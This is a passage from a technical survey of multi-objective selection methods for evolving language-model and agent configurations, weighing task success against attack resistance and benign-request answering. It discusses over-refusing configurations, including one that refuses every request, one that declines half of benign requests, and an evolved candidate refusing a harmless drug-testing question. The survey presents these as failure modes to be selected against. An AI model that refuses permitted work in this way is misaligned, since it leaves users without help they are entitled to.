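### Rank reversal

Whether one candidate ranks above another can depend on which others are in the pool. In a pool of A, C, D and F, A has a net score of 0 and D has −1. If B and the configuration that refuses every request are added, A falls to −1 because B outranks it, and D rises to 0 because it outranks the refusing configuration, which nobody would want to deploy. D now ranks third, after B and C, although neither A's nor D's scores on the individual objectives have changed.

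Figueira and colleagues accept that most ELECTRE methods allow such reversals. They argue that a reversal is a useful sign that the comparison between the two candidates was not robust, and that a stable ranking can still be meaningless if it depends on arbitrary conversions between scales. They add that reversals occur only when the set of options changes, which does not happen in many practical decisions.

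That last point is not very reassuring here, because an evolutionary search changes its options in every generation. A parent could lose its place because mutation happened to produce several poor candidates that its rival outranks. The warning is also less useful in an automated search, where there may be nobody checking each generation's rankings.

Some outranking methods compare candidates with fixed standards instead of with each other. ELECTRE TRI-B assigns each candidate to a category, such as "reject" or "acceptable after changes", by comparing it with boundaries that the decision maker sets beforehand. A candidate's category doesn't depend on its rivals, and Figueira and colleagues report that neither rank reversal nor intransitivity arises. But many candidates can land in the same category, so a search still needs a way to choose among them.

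Many evolutionary algorithms choose parents with probabilities based on a numerical score, which outranking does not directly supply. In 2010, Figueira and colleagues wrote that no outranking method could yet assign scores convincingly. *Electre-Score* (2019) proposes a method that does so. Net scores and layers can also serve as the numerical score, though net scores are subject to rank reversal.

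### Use on AI systems

No published study appears to have used outranking to select language-model or agent configurations during a search, though such work could easily exist under other names.

The closest related work ranks finished models. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) compares models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and classification. It uses published results from the MTEB benchmark and treats each dataset as a criterion. It applies five ranking methods, including PROMETHEE II with two preference functions, and combines each method with three ways of setting the weights, which gives 15 rankings.

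Only a small group of models stayed near the top across tasks, ranking methods and samples of the data. In French text clustering, for example, two models with 8 billion parameters ranked high under nearly all the variations, while the rank of the smaller multilingual-e5-large varied widely. So the choice of ranking method mattered less for the strongest models than for weaker ones, much as B survived most changes of rule in the example.

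The weights in that study were either equal or computed from the table of scores, so they did not reflect anyone's preferences. The rankings also had no effect on which models were built next. Testing outranking as a selection rule would require running the same search with and without it, on the same budget, and asking the decision maker to judge the surviving models.

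## Selection guided by floors, aspiration points and comparisons

An outranking model for three objectives can need 13 numbers, and many decision makers find it easier to name a minimum score (a floor), describe the system they would like (an aspiration point) or say which of two systems they prefer. Floors and priority orders change which candidates rank ahead of others, while aspiration points and weights change how the algorithm orders candidates within a front. Answers to comparisons feed a model that does either.

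### Safety floors and constraint-domination

A safety floor is a minimum safety score that a candidate must reach before its other scores count. Deb and colleagues built such limits into NSGA-II by replacing Pareto dominance with constraint-domination. Candidate X constraint-dominates Y in any of three cases:

- X meets every floor and Y does not.
- Both miss at least one floor, and X has the smaller total shortfall.
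- Both meet every floor, and X Pareto-dominates Y.

The rest of the algorithm stays the same. With a floor of 75 on attacks resisted, B, C, D and E qualify. B dominates E, so B, C and D form the first front and fill the three places. E ranks next, followed by F, which is 13 points below the floor, and A, which is 15 below. Without the floor, NSGA-II kept A, D and F.

D survives because the floor covers only safety. Adding a floor of 70 on benign requests answered removes D, and the survivors become B, C and E. E is dominated, but it takes the third place because it meets both floors and the remaining non-dominated candidates do not.

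The decision maker has to know what score on each test is good enough, and can easily set floors that no candidate in the search meets. Suppose the floors are 85 on attacks resisted and 85 on benign requests. None of the six candidates meets both, so the algorithm stops comparing task success and ranks them by the unweighted sum of their shortfalls. The sums are 5 for B and C, 7 for E, 23 for F, 25 for A and 35 for D, so the search again keeps B, C and E. Adding the shortfalls requires the floors to be on a common scale.

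Floors can also select candidates that a weighted sum cannot. With task success and attacks resisted as the only objectives, no weights rank F first. If the search instead maximises task success subject to a floor of 61 on attacks resisted, F ranks first with 85, ahead of B with 84. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, uses the same formulation in MOPO, a gradient-based algorithm for training language models that maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

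### Near misses

A hard floor ranks a system that misses it by one point below every system that meets it, however weak those systems are on other objectives. Suppose the floor is 81 percent of attacks resisted, and the configuration that refuses every request has replaced E. C, D and the refusing configuration all meet the floor, and none dominates another, so they fill the three places. B resists 80 percent of attacks and completes 84 percent of tasks, but it loses its place to the refusing configuration, which completes no tasks.

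Sampling error makes this worse. On a test with 100 independent attacks, a configuration that truly resists 84 percent of attacks will fall below a floor of 81 percent about one time in six, and one that truly resists 78 percent will pass more than one time in four. Discarding near misses also removes potential parents, because a small mutation of B might clear the floor while keeping most of B's usefulness.

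If there is room, constraint-domination keeps candidates that miss the floor, starting with those that miss it by the least. If the refusing configuration were absent, B would take the third place, behind C and D. Designers can make near misses more likely to survive by starting with a low floor and raising it as the population improves, or by reserving some places for candidates just below the floor.

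Desirability functions soften the limit by converting each score to a value from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully satisfied), as Li and colleagues describe. Suppose desirability for attacks resisted is 0 up to 70 points, rises in a straight line to 1 at 85 and stays there. B gets 0.67, E gets 0.53, and C and D both get 1. C now dominates D because they tie on safety and C is better on the other two objectives. Rejecting candidates with a value of 0 removes A and F. The decision maker must supply two numbers per objective instead of one, but a candidate that scores 84 loses only a fifteenth of the safety value.

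Another option is to penalize missing a floor, though the size of the penalty is hard to set. Agnihotri notes that penalty methods in reinforcement learning often enforce constraints weakly or make training oscillate.

### Priority orders and floors relative to other systems

Lexicographic selection compares candidates on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The decision maker only has to put the objectives in order of importance. The six configurations rank D, C, B, E, F, A when attacks resisted comes first, and A, F, B, E, C, D when task success comes first.

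No two of the six tie on any objective, so only the first objective has any effect. With safety first, the configuration that refuses every request would beat all of them. Treating scores within 10 points of the best as tied would help, because C and D would then tie on safety and C would win on task success. But the decision maker would have to choose this tolerance.

Floors work well with a priority order because they prevent the first objective from overriding everything else. Jiang and colleagues choose which agent run to deploy this way. A candidate c is eligible if

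uⱼ(c) ≥ uⱼ(c₀) − εⱼ

for every protected objective j, where c₀ is the run of the original agent and εⱼ is the permitted loss. In their travel-planning experiments, a candidate had to match the original agent on both task performance and safety. The rule then picked the eligible candidate with the best trajectory quality, a measure of how valid and well supported the agent's steps were, and used safety and task performance to break ties. If no new candidate qualifies, the original run remains as a fallback.

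In the running example, suppose E is the original agent and the floors are its scores on task success and attacks resisted. Only B and E meet both floors, and B is selected if benign requests have the highest priority. If C is the original agent instead, no other configuration matches it on both objectives, so C is kept. With floors set this way, the decision maker doesn't have to choose absolute scores, but the safety standard is low if the original agent is unsafe.

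Jiang and colleagues also use a moving floor when choosing parents. To improve a secondary objective, the algorithm considers as parents only archive members whose score on the primary objective is within a set tolerance of the best. With task success as the primary objective and a tolerance of 10 points, A, B and F qualify, and B becomes the parent for safety. With a tolerance of 15 points the parent would be C, and with 30 points it would be D.

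Goal vectors give priority to objectives that have not yet met their goals. Li and colleagues regard Fonseca and Fleming's MOGA, which used goal vectors in its dominance relation, as the earliest preference-based method of this kind. With goals of 80, 75 and 80, both A and F miss only the safety goal. F therefore ranks above A, because it resists 62 percent of attacks and A resists 60 percent, and A's lead on task success doesn't count. Tan and colleagues later extended the method to let the decision maker mark each goal as hard or soft.

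### Aspiration points and the achievement function

An aspiration point z lists a desired score for each objective. Wierzbicki introduced the idea, and a common way to use it is the achievement function

s(X) = maxⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − uⱼ(X)),

where a lower value is better. It ranks each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from what the decision maker asked for. The table applies it to the first front with equal weights. Each point lists task success, attacks resisted and benign requests answered, in that order.

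| Aspiration point | A | B | C | D | F | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 60, 95) | 3 | 7 | 15 | 45 | 5 | A, F, B |
| (85, 90, 85) | 30 | 10 | 7 | 35 | 28 | C, B, F |
| (80, 98, 80) | 38 | 18 | 8 | 30 | 36 | C, B, D |

The choice of aspiration point therefore changes which configurations survive. Removing dominated candidates first still matters, because E would otherwise take the third place under the second and third points, with values of 12 and 20 respectively.

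A decision maker can set an aspiration point without knowing what is attainable. If every score in the point is 100, the function still ranks the candidates and keeps B, C and F, whose worst shortfalls are 20, 22 and 38. But aspirations that no candidate comes close to meeting can have side effects. With aspirations of 80 on the other two objectives, D replaces F in third place once the safety aspiration exceeds 92. Raising the safety aspiration from 90 to 95 may seem a small change to the decision maker, but it selects D, which refuses half of all benign requests.

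The achievement function still works when the aspiration point is too easy to reach. With aspirations of 75 on every objective, B has a value of −5, so it exceeds every aspiration by at least 5 points and ranks ahead of C and E, which have −3. The function must keep the sign of each difference for this to work. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) gives the related Chebyshev formula with absolute differences from an ideal point, |uⱼ(X) − zⱼ|. The absolute value is harmless there because no score exceeds an ideal point. If a designer replaced the ideal point with (75, 75, 75), the formula would penalise candidates for exceeding the aspirations. E would rank first with 10, ahead of B with 13, even though B dominates E.

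The maximum also depends only on the worst shortfall. If the aspiration point is (85, 90, 85), a copy of B with a task score of 80 instead of 84 would tie with B, because both are 10 points short on safety. Adding a very small multiple of the sum of all shortfalls breaks the tie in B's favour.

### R-NSGA-II, g-dominance and r-dominance

R-NSGA-II sorts candidates into fronts as usual, then replaces crowding distance with weighted Euclidean distance to the aspiration point. For all three points in the table, it keeps the same configurations as the achievement function, whether or not each objective is divided by its range. This rule alone would fill the population with near-copies, so R-NSGA-II groups candidates that lie within a distance ε of each other and favours one from each group. With the point (90, 60, 95) and a radius of 10 points, A and F fall in the same group. A survives because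 it is closer to the aspiration point, and B and C take the other places.

The aspiration point has more influence when it is built into the dominance relation, because it then affects the fronts. Under g-dominance, candidates that meet all the aspirations or none of them rank ahead of candidates that meet only some. With aspirations of 75 on every objective, B, C and E meet all three, so they survive.

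None of the three points in the table affects selection under g-dominance, because for each point, all six configurations meet some aspirations and miss others. So NSGA-II would keep A, D and F whichever point the decision maker chose.

Li and colleagues warn that g-dominance can rank a dominated candidate above the one that dominates it. This happens here when the aspiration point is (83, 85, 90). E meets none of these aspirations, while every other configuration meets at least one. E therefore ranks first, ahead of B, even though B is better on every objective.

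Under r-dominance, Pareto dominance always holds. If neither candidate Pareto-dominates the other, X r-dominates Y when

(distance of Y from z − distance of X from z) / (largest distance − smallest distance) > δ,

where the largest and smallest distances are those in the current population. The decision maker sets δ between 0 and 1. At 0, any closer candidate wins. At 1, the point has no effect and only Pareto dominance remains.

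For the point (85, 90, 85), the distances are 8.6 for C, 10.5 for B, 12.4 for E, 29.7 for F, 31.2 for A and 43.9 for D. With δ at 0.3, a candidate must be 10.6 closer to the point than another to be preferred on distance. B and C form the first front, and E is alone on the second because it is more than 10.6 closer than A, D and F. The search keeps B, C and E. So r-dominance never ranks E above B, but it can rank E above non-dominated candidates far from the point.

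### The width of the region

An aspiration point z gives a location to search around but doesn't set the size of the region. Tanabe (2023), in *On the Unbounded External Archive and Population Size*, defines the region of interest as the part of the best attainable front within a radius r of the front's closest point to z. For z = (85, 90, 85), the closest member of the example's front is C. A radius of 10 includes only C, and a radius of 15 adds B. The next candidate, F, enters only when the radius exceeds 32.

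If the region around the aspiration point is narrow, the decision maker has few candidates to choose from, and the search may lose the ones it needs if the point was a poor guess. Widening the region brings back the large front that the point was supposed to reduce. The right radius depends on how the candidates are spaced, which nobody knows before the search.

Tanabe's remedy is to keep every non-dominated candidate found in an unbounded archive, while leaving the population free to concentrate near the point. After the run, his procedure takes the archive member closest to the point and adds all those within the radius. If there are too few, it adds the next nearest, and if there are too many, it selects an evenly spread subset. A decision maker who moves the point can apply the procedure again without another search, although candidates may be sparse in regions the search avoided.

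He found that the archive and this procedure significantly improved preference-based algorithms such as R-NSGA-II. With small evaluation budgets, most of these algorithms also worked well with smaller populations than researchers usually choose, even with many objectives. This is encouraging for AI searches, where keeping an archive takes almost no resources compared with evaluating candidates. But the earlier studies he lists used populations of 20 to 660 and at least 2,000 evaluations, so "smaller" may still mean far more candidates than an agent search can evaluate.

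### Sampled weights and MOCHA

A decision maker who cannot name an aspiration point or exact weights can let the algorithm draw weights at random, perhaps from a limited range. *MOCHA* (Tanjim, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) applies weighted Chebyshev selection to agents' skill files. The method has to raise task performance within platform limits. For instance, some platforms truncate the description that determines when an agent loads a skill, and skills loaded together must share the model's limited context.

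The Chebyshev rule is the achievement function with z set to the best score found on each objective. It is appealing because every non-dominated candidate can win for some choice of weights, even one in a non-convex part of the front. Suppose a non-dominated candidate X falls short of the best score on every objective, and each weight is proportional to 1 divided by X's shortfall on that objective. All of X's weighted shortfalls are then equal. A rival with a smaller maximum would need a smaller shortfall than X on every objective, but then it would dominate X. If X has the best score on an objective, a very large weight on that objective has the same effect.

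In the example, the best scores are 90, 99 and 95. If every set of weights that sums to 1 is equally likely, C wins 37 percent of draws, B 35 percent, F 12 percent, A 10 percent and D 6 percent. E never wins. Random weights therefore most often select C and B, the two balanced configurations that crowding distance discarded.

Limiting the range of weights expresses a preference, unlike sampling uniformly from the full range. If attacks resisted must receive at least half the total weight, C wins 74 percent of draws and D wins the other 26 percent. B never wins, because its 19-point safety shortfall then outweighs all of C's shortfalls. If the minimum is 30 percent, B wins 13 percent of draws, C 74 percent and D 13 percent. A decision maker could reasonably regard either minimum as moderate support for safety, so it helps to check which known candidates a range can select before using it.

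*MOCHA* anneals its search, moving from exploration to exploitation as it uses up its budget of agent runs. Under an exponential schedule, exploration shrinks by a constant factor at each step. A factor of 0.9 leaves 35 percent of the initial amount after ten steps and 12 percent after twenty. MOCHA-Select, Jiang and colleagues' adaptation for single queries, instead switches halfway through the search to a different rule for accepting new candidates.

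Tanjim and colleagues tested their method on six skills, covering fact verification, questions whose answers draw on several documents, science questions and code debugging. They report that with 1,000 runs, existing optimisers failed to improve the starting skill on four of the six, while theirs improved all six. Wizwand's *Multi-objective Agent Optimization on 6 Agent Skill Tasks* (2026), a page that collects results for comparison, lists the averages.

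| Method | Average correctness | Hypervolume | Skills on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOCHA | 0.675 | 0.531 | 3.6 |
| ProTeGi | 0.628 | 0.514 | 1.6 |
| TextGrad | 0.620 | 0.515 | 1.6 |
| GEPA | 0.619 | 0.514 | 1.6 |

Correctness was 7.5 percent higher than with ProTeGi, the strongest baseline. The gain was largest on FEVER, a fact-verification benchmark, at 14.9 percent, and was 10.4 percent on TheoremQA, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions. Hypervolume improved by only about 3 percent.

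All the methods used the same mutation operator and received the same written feedback on each objective, which makes it more likely that the gains came from how the method selects candidates. However, the comparison with the baselines does not separate the effect of the Chebyshev rule from that of the annealing. The trade-off was between correctness and platform limits, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety. They measure the quality and variety of the skills found, not whether a person who restricts the weights gets the skills they want.

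Having varied weights may matter more than how they are chosen. *LEMUR* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that learns from preference feedback, trains a population of policies with equally spaced weights and adjusts the weights during training. On a simulated running robot, fixed weights and weights drawn at random for every update gave comparable returns. *LEMUR* keeps the adjustment because it helped in other environments, so the result may be specific to that task.

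### Learning from comparisons

All the methods so far require the decision maker to express preferences as numbers or an order of priority. In interactive methods, the decision maker instead compares actual candidates while the search runs. The algorithm presents a few pairs, fits a model to the answers, uses the model to rank the population for some generations, and then presents more pairs.

BC-EMO, which Battiti and Passerini introduced in 2010, first runs ordinary NSGA-II to obtain reasonable candidates. It then asks the decision maker to rank a small sample and fits a support vector machine, a standard machine-learning method, to the resulting pairs. In its simplest form, the machine looks for a value function U(X) = w · φ(X), where φ(X) is a list of features computed from X's scores. For every pair in which the person prefers X to Y, it requires

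w · (φ(X) − φ(Y)) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0,

and minimises ½‖w‖² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the ξ values. Each ξ measures how far the model departs from one answer. The learned value then replaces crowding distance within each front. If the model had learned equal weights on the three scores, it would rank the first front B, C, then A and F together, then D. Since dominance still comes first, E could not take the third place as it did under the plain weighted sum.

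Several value functions are usually consistent with a few answers about preferences. The NEMO methods of Branke and colleagues, which Li and colleagues review, differ in how they handle this ambiguity.

- NEMO-0 picks one representative function and ranks everyone by it.
- NEMO-I considers every function that fits. X ranks ahead of Y only if all of them agree, and this relation takes the place of Pareto dominance.
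- NEMO-II reduces the computation by comparing each candidate with all the others as a set, instead of pair by pair.

A single answer can have a large effect. Suppose the value function is a weighted sum with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ on task success, attacks resisted and benign requests, and the decision maker prefers B to C. B leads C by 6 and 8 points and trails by 10 on attacks resisted, so

6w₁ + 8w₃ > 10w₂, which means w₂ < 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₃.

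B's lead over D is 24w₁ + 38w₃ − 19w₂. Given the limit on w₂, this is greater than 12.6w₁ + 22.8w₃, which is positive, so B beats D under every weighted sum that fits the answer. The same calculation shows that A, C, E and F also beat D. No configuration beats A, B or F under every such sum, so these three form the first front and survive.

If the decision maker prefers C to B instead, C and D form the first front and B is alone on the second. B, C and D then survive, as they do with a safety floor of 75. The decision maker can reach this result by answering one question, without having thought about weights or floors.

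### How much the model assumes

The person never compared D with anything. The conclusion that D comes last follows from the assumption that each point of safety has the same value everywhere on the scale. NEMO allows more flexible additive functions,

U(X) = v₁(u₁(X)) + v₂(u₂(X)) + v₃(u₃(X)),

where each vⱼ can be any curve that never falls as the score rises. With such curves, the value of attack resistance could jump between 90 and 99, so preferring B to C implies nothing about D. The first front becomes A, B, D and F. If crowding distance then decides among them, A, D and F survive, and the answer has changed nothing.

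Simple models therefore need fewer answers than flexible ones but may extrapolate wrongly. Choosing a single function early is also risky. Phelps and Köksalan's method uses the linear function that separates the preferred candidates most clearly. With "B over C" as the only answer, that function puts all the weight on benign requests, where B has its largest lead over C, so it ignores safety and ranks F and A above B.

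Inconsistent answers are almost inevitable in a long session. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being a mistake, ten independent answers have a 65 percent chance of including at least one. Suppose the decision maker prefers B to C but then prefers D to B. No weighted sum fits both answers. The second may be a mistake, or the person may place a high value on near-complete resistance to attacks, which a flexible additive function could represent. But if the answers form a cycle, such as B over C, C over F and F over B, no value function fits them all.

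When a decision maker's answers contradict each other, a method that considers only functions consistent with every answer must drop an answer or ask again. BC-EMO can continue because its model may violate some answers, with a penalty. This can hide the contradiction from the decision maker, so a designer should report which answers the model failed to fit.

Two people may also have consistent preferences that differ from each other. *LEMUR* includes tests with two simulated teachers who weight two objectives differently, from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) at the mildest to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) at the most extreme. If those weights applied to task success and attacks resisted, both teachers would prefer C to B under the mildest weights, but under the most extreme weights one would prefer B and the other C. Pooling their answers as if they came from one decision maker would then make that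 person appear inconsistent, although the answers came from two people who want different systems.

Comparisons require less knowledge in advance than floors or aspiration points, but they take more of the person's time. With 32 candidates there are 496 pairs, so the algorithm has to choose which to show. The most informative pairs are those on which the remaining value functions disagree. In an early generation, the best candidates may resist only 40 or 50 percent of attacks, and a choice between them may not predict how the same person would choose between 90 and 99 percent. BC-EMO's initial period without questions reduces this problem, but the search may discard candidates the person would have liked before the questions begin.

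## Experiments on language models and agents

Most experiments on AI systems compare a complete search method with other ways of training a model or improving an agent, so the selection rule is only one of several differences. A single run can take tens or hundreds of GPU-hours, which leaves little compute for testing each part separately. Two searches over trained weights come closest to testing selection rules directly.

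### NSGA-II on adapters

Guo and colleagues evolved their adapters to avoid what they call preference collapse, in which gradient training settles into one style of answer and neglects less common preferences. Their search used a population of 32 adapters over 50 generations, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the objectives. They ran each method in the comparison 30 times, with 48 GPU-hours per run.

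NSGA-II selects the adapters that survive in the population. A separate archive divides each objective into ten bands, which gives 1,000 cells, and holds at most one adapter per cell. A new adapter enters if its cell is empty or if it dominates the adapter already there. Archive members do not compete for places in the population, but crossover uses them as partners.

This archive is more permissive than the grid archive that compares boxes, because it does not empty a cell when another cell dominates it. It would keep all six configurations in the running example, even E, whose safety score of 78 falls in a lower band than B's 80. The final archives held 187 adapters on average.

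Guo and colleagues' main measure is preference coverage, the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60 percent. In the table, DPO and ORPO are gradient methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that optimises one weighted sum.

| Method | Coverage (%) | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1 | – |
| ORPO | 70.0 | – |
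| CMA-ES | 72.5 | 0.71 |
| MOEA/D | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| SMS-EMOA | 78.2 | 0.82 |
| NSGA-II with archive | 82.5 | 0.84 |
| NSGA-II without archive | 71.2 | 0.79 |
| NSGA-II with archive, without crowding distance | 70.0 | 0.81 |

The archive seems to account for the lead over the other evolutionary methods. Without it, NSGA-II covers fewer clusters than SMS-EMOA, MOEA/D or even the single weighted sum. Guo and colleagues describe no archive for those three methods. They also credit the archive, arguing that it adapts to irregular preferences better than fixed weights do. Giving every method the same archive would show how much the selection rule contributes.

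Removing crowding distance lowers coverage to 70.0 percent, a larger drop than removing any other component causes. Crowding distance also affects the variety of answers slightly more than the archive does. The archive has a larger effect on hypervolume and on accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a model recognises the better of two answers. That accuracy falls from 75.5 percent to 73.1 percent without the archive and to 74.0 percent without crowding distance.

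Population size also affected coverage. With eight adapters instead of 32, coverage was 75.1 percent. In a population of eight, up to six places can go to adapters with an extreme score on some objective. With 64 adapters, coverage was 84.2 percent, but the gain over 32 was not statistically significant.

### One model or a whole archive

The comparison with ORPO may be between a single model and a whole archive. Guo and colleagues do not specify which adapters the coverage figure describes. Their theory defines coverage as the number of preference types represented in a set of solutions, and they compare the theory's prediction with the measured figure. In comparing the resources each method needs, they also list more than 100 models for their own method and one for each gradient method. Both points suggest that the figure describes the whole archive.

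If a cluster counts as covered whenever any adapter in the archive handles it, a larger set of adapters has an advantage under any selection rule. Two ORPO models that each cover 70 percent of the clusters would together cover 85 percent, more than the archive's 82.5 percent, if the second handled half of the clusters the first missed. Guo and colleagues ran ORPO with 30 random seeds, so they could measure the combined coverage of several ORPO models, although a fair test would also have to split the 48 GPU-hours among those models.

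The theory does not support the result as well as it appears to. For k preference types, it gives expected coverage of at least

k(1 − e^(−μT/(gᵐc))),

where μ is the population size, T the number of generations, gᵐ the number of cells and c the average number of cells per type. Guo and colleagues report that this predicts about 80 percent with 32 adapters, 50 generations, 1,000 cells and c of about 4. But the exponent is then 1,600/4,000 = 0.4, and the formula gives 33 percent. It gives 80 percent only without c. A lower bound of 33 percent is consistent with the measured coverage but does little to explain it.

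### Quality, conflict and the scorers

The evolved adapters do slightly better than ORPO on ordinary quality measures. Their accuracy on RewardBench is 75.5 percent, against 75.0 for ORPO, and 91.2 percent of their responses to 500 adversarial prompts are safe, against 89.7. Without training another model, a user can instead choose the archive's most harmless adapter that is still acceptably helpful, which raises the safe share to 93.8 percent and lowers RewardBench accuracy to 74.8.

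Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores come from imperfect substitutes for human judgement, and they did no human evaluation. Some scorers were used in both the search and the final tests. Llama Guard 3, for example, scored harmlessness during the search and then judged the safety test. The honesty test used all 817 TruthfulQA questions, including the 100 that had guided selection. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect adaptation to these scorers. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in the search, 91.2 percent of the safety-focused adapter's responses were safe, compared with 86.4 percent for ORPO.

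Across the final archives, helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67, which is direct evidence that the two objectives conflict. Selection probably exaggerates this conflict, because NSGA-II favours adapters that no other adapter dominates, and among those, higher helpfulness tends to come with lower harmlessness. Honesty was more weakly correlated with both objectives, at −0.31 with helpfulness and 0.18 with harmlessness.

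The conflict was also fairly mild. Some adapters scored above 0.85 on helpfulness and 0.76 on harmlessness, while others scored above 0.95 on harmlessness and 0.72 on helpfulness. Neither group resembles D, which fails on half of all benign requests. About 38 percent of the adapters in the archive were balanced, 34 percent favoured helpfulness and 28 percent favoured safety.

### Mixing frozen experts

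In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) evolved a much smaller part of the model. They trained one adapter, called an expert, for each objective and then froze the experts. Each candidate is a gating network with about a million parameters. At every layer of the language model, the gating network uses the model's internal state to set how much each expert contributes, so the mix can differ between an innocent question and a risky one.

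They tested the method on three tasks with the model LLaMA-2-7B, using reward models as scorers:

- Beaver, which sets helpfulness against safety on questions that are often dangerous to answer
- Assistant, which scores dialogue on harmlessness, helpfulness and humour
- Summary, which scores news summaries on quality, faithfulness and similarity to the source

Beaver used a population of 20 for 30 generations. Assistant and Summary each used 40 gating networks, Assistant for 105 generations and Summary for 80.

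The selection rule discards every dominated candidate, then fills the new population by repeatedly adding the candidate that increases hypervolume the most. SMS-EMOA instead removes the candidate that contributes the least, which can lead to a different selection. With all three objectives and a bad point of zero, the first method adds B, which dominates the most volume on its own, then C and A, whereas removing the smallest contributors leaves A, C and D.

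The hypervolume is 707,040 for A, B and C, and 711,000 for A, C and D. This contradicts Kong and colleagues' claims that greedy addition finds the best possible set when there are at most three objectives, and that the population's hypervolume on a given batch of prompts never falls from one generation to the next. If A, C and D were the parents and B, E and F the offspring, the rule would replace D with B and lose 3,960 units. Greedy addition is still guaranteed to reach at least 63 percent of the best possible hypervolume. The loss in the example is under 1 percent, and many decision makers would welcome the exchange.

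Each generation scores parents and offspring on about 1,000 fresh prompts, so a candidate that was lucky once has to be lucky again. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the chance that a weak candidate passes one generation through luck by

2e^(−2Dδ²),

where D is the number of prompts and δ is how far the candidate falls short on some objective. With 1,024 prompts and a shortfall of 5 points, the bound is 1.2 percent. For shortfalls below about 1.8 points it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

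Kong and colleagues also tried to reward consistency. They required a candidate to be non-dominated both on the current prompts and on its average over earlier ones, and gave it a bonus for each batch it had been through. The final front was worse because new candidates could not match the bonuses that older ones had accumulated, so the population stopped improving.

### Where separately trained models still win

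For each task, Kong and colleagues chose 11 or 21 sets of preference weights. For each set, their method selects the most suitable gating network from the evolved front. Rewarded Soups, one of the baselines, averages the experts' parameters in proportion to the preference weights. The reference method, MORLHF, uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each set, for a total of 53 models. The table gives averages over the sets of preference weights.

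| Task | Measure | Evolved gating | Rewarded Soups | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Weighted sum (higher is better) | 0.776 | 0.750 | 0.709 |
| Beaver | Chebyshev distance (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.190 | 0.236 |
| Summary | Weighted sum | 0.730 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Summary | Chebyshev distance | 0.159 | 0.200 | 0.268 |
| Assistant | Weighted sum | 0.732 | 0.701 | 0.746 |
| Assistant | Chebyshev distance | 0.149 | 0.169 | 0.165 |

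On the Assistant task, the separate models achieve a better weighted sum and cover more of the front. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the frozen experts, since a gating network can only mix abilities the experts already have. Training separate models took about 944 GPU-hours across the three tasks, compared with about 502 for training the experts and evolving the gating networks.

The comparison gives the evolved front an advantage, because for each set of weights the evolutionary method can choose any gating network it has found, while the reference must use the model trained for those exact weights. On Beaver, with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on safety, the reference model scores 0.486. The model trained for safety alone has a safety score of 0.651, so it would score at least 0.9 × 0.651 = 0.586 under the same weights. Letting every method choose from all its models would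 narrow some of the gaps in the table.

The most useful result for choosing a selection rule comes from Kong and colleagues, who replaced greedy hypervolume with crowding distance and left the rest of the search unchanged. They tested this version on Beaver with two base models.

| Base model | Rule | Weighted sum | Chebyshev distance | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Greedy hypervolume | 0.776 | 0.135 | 0.807 |
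| LLaMA-2-7B | Crowding distance | 0.771 | 0.136 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2-7B | Greedy hypervolume | 0.806 | 0.121 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2-7B | Crowding distance | 0.802 | 0.125 | 0.879 |

Greedy hypervolume scores slightly higher in every comparison. Its higher hypervolume is expected, because the rule selects for hypervolume. The utilities are a more independent test, and they improve by about half a percentage point. The greedy version's results varied little across three runs, but the table includes no such spread for crowding distance.

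Beaver has only two objectives, the number for which crowding distance works best. Proofs about NSGA-II predict problems with three or more. Two of the three tasks had three objectives, but Kong and colleagues left them out of this test because of the computation required. The design of the candidates mattered much more on LLaMA-2-7B, where using a single mix for all layers cut hypervolume from 0.807 to 0.654. On Qwen2-7B, hypervolume fell only from 0.888 to 0.871.

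Sample responses show how candidates along the front differ. Asked how to hack a computer network, the most helpful candidate began to explain, a balanced one refused and suggested learning about network security, and the safest gave a one-line refusal. The balanced response scored 0.65 on helpfulness and 0.74 on safety, while the safest scored 0.35 lower on helpfulness (0.30) and only 0.05 higher on safety (0.79). The safest candidate also refused to answer when asked whether it knew much about drug testing. A selection rule that rewards hypervolume may keep such candidates for the same reason that it kept D.

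### Scaffolds, skills and prompts

Rosser and Foerster's *AgentBreeder* search treated capability and safety as separate objectives. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models answering directly and through three scaffolds. It cites the search's 79.4 percent safety uplift as evidence that scaffold design is "a first-class safety variable".

The 79.4 percent is an average improvement in scores on a safety benchmark, not the share of attacks that the scaffolds resist. Percentage gains depend heavily on the starting score. In the run on science questions, the safest scaffold scored 95.2 on safety and the plain agent scored 29.2, a difference of 66 points, or 226 percent. If the plain agent had scored 60, the same final score would be a gain of 59 percent.

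The uplift also does not account for helpfulness, most of which that scaffold had lost. So the result shows that changing a scaffold can greatly alter safety scores, but the average does not distinguish useful caution from indiscriminate refusal.

*SkillMOO* used NSGA-II to trade pass rate against cost, and it provides no evidence on safety. Its population is four, so when the front contains more than four bundles, crowding distance reserves two places for the cheapest bundle and the one with the highest pass rate, leaving two for the trade-offs in between.

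*Survival of the Safest* (2024), an earlier method for evolving prompts, avoids computing a front by alternating between selection for performance and selection for security. A simple version would first keep the four configurations with the highest task success, A, F, B and E, and then keep the three of these that resist the most attacks, B, E and F. In the opposite order, it would keep B, C and E. Both orders exclude the two extremes, A and D, but both keep E, which B dominates. For populations of this size, alternation saves almost no time, because sorting a front takes far less time than testing a single agent.

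### A joint score for accuracy, safety and tokens

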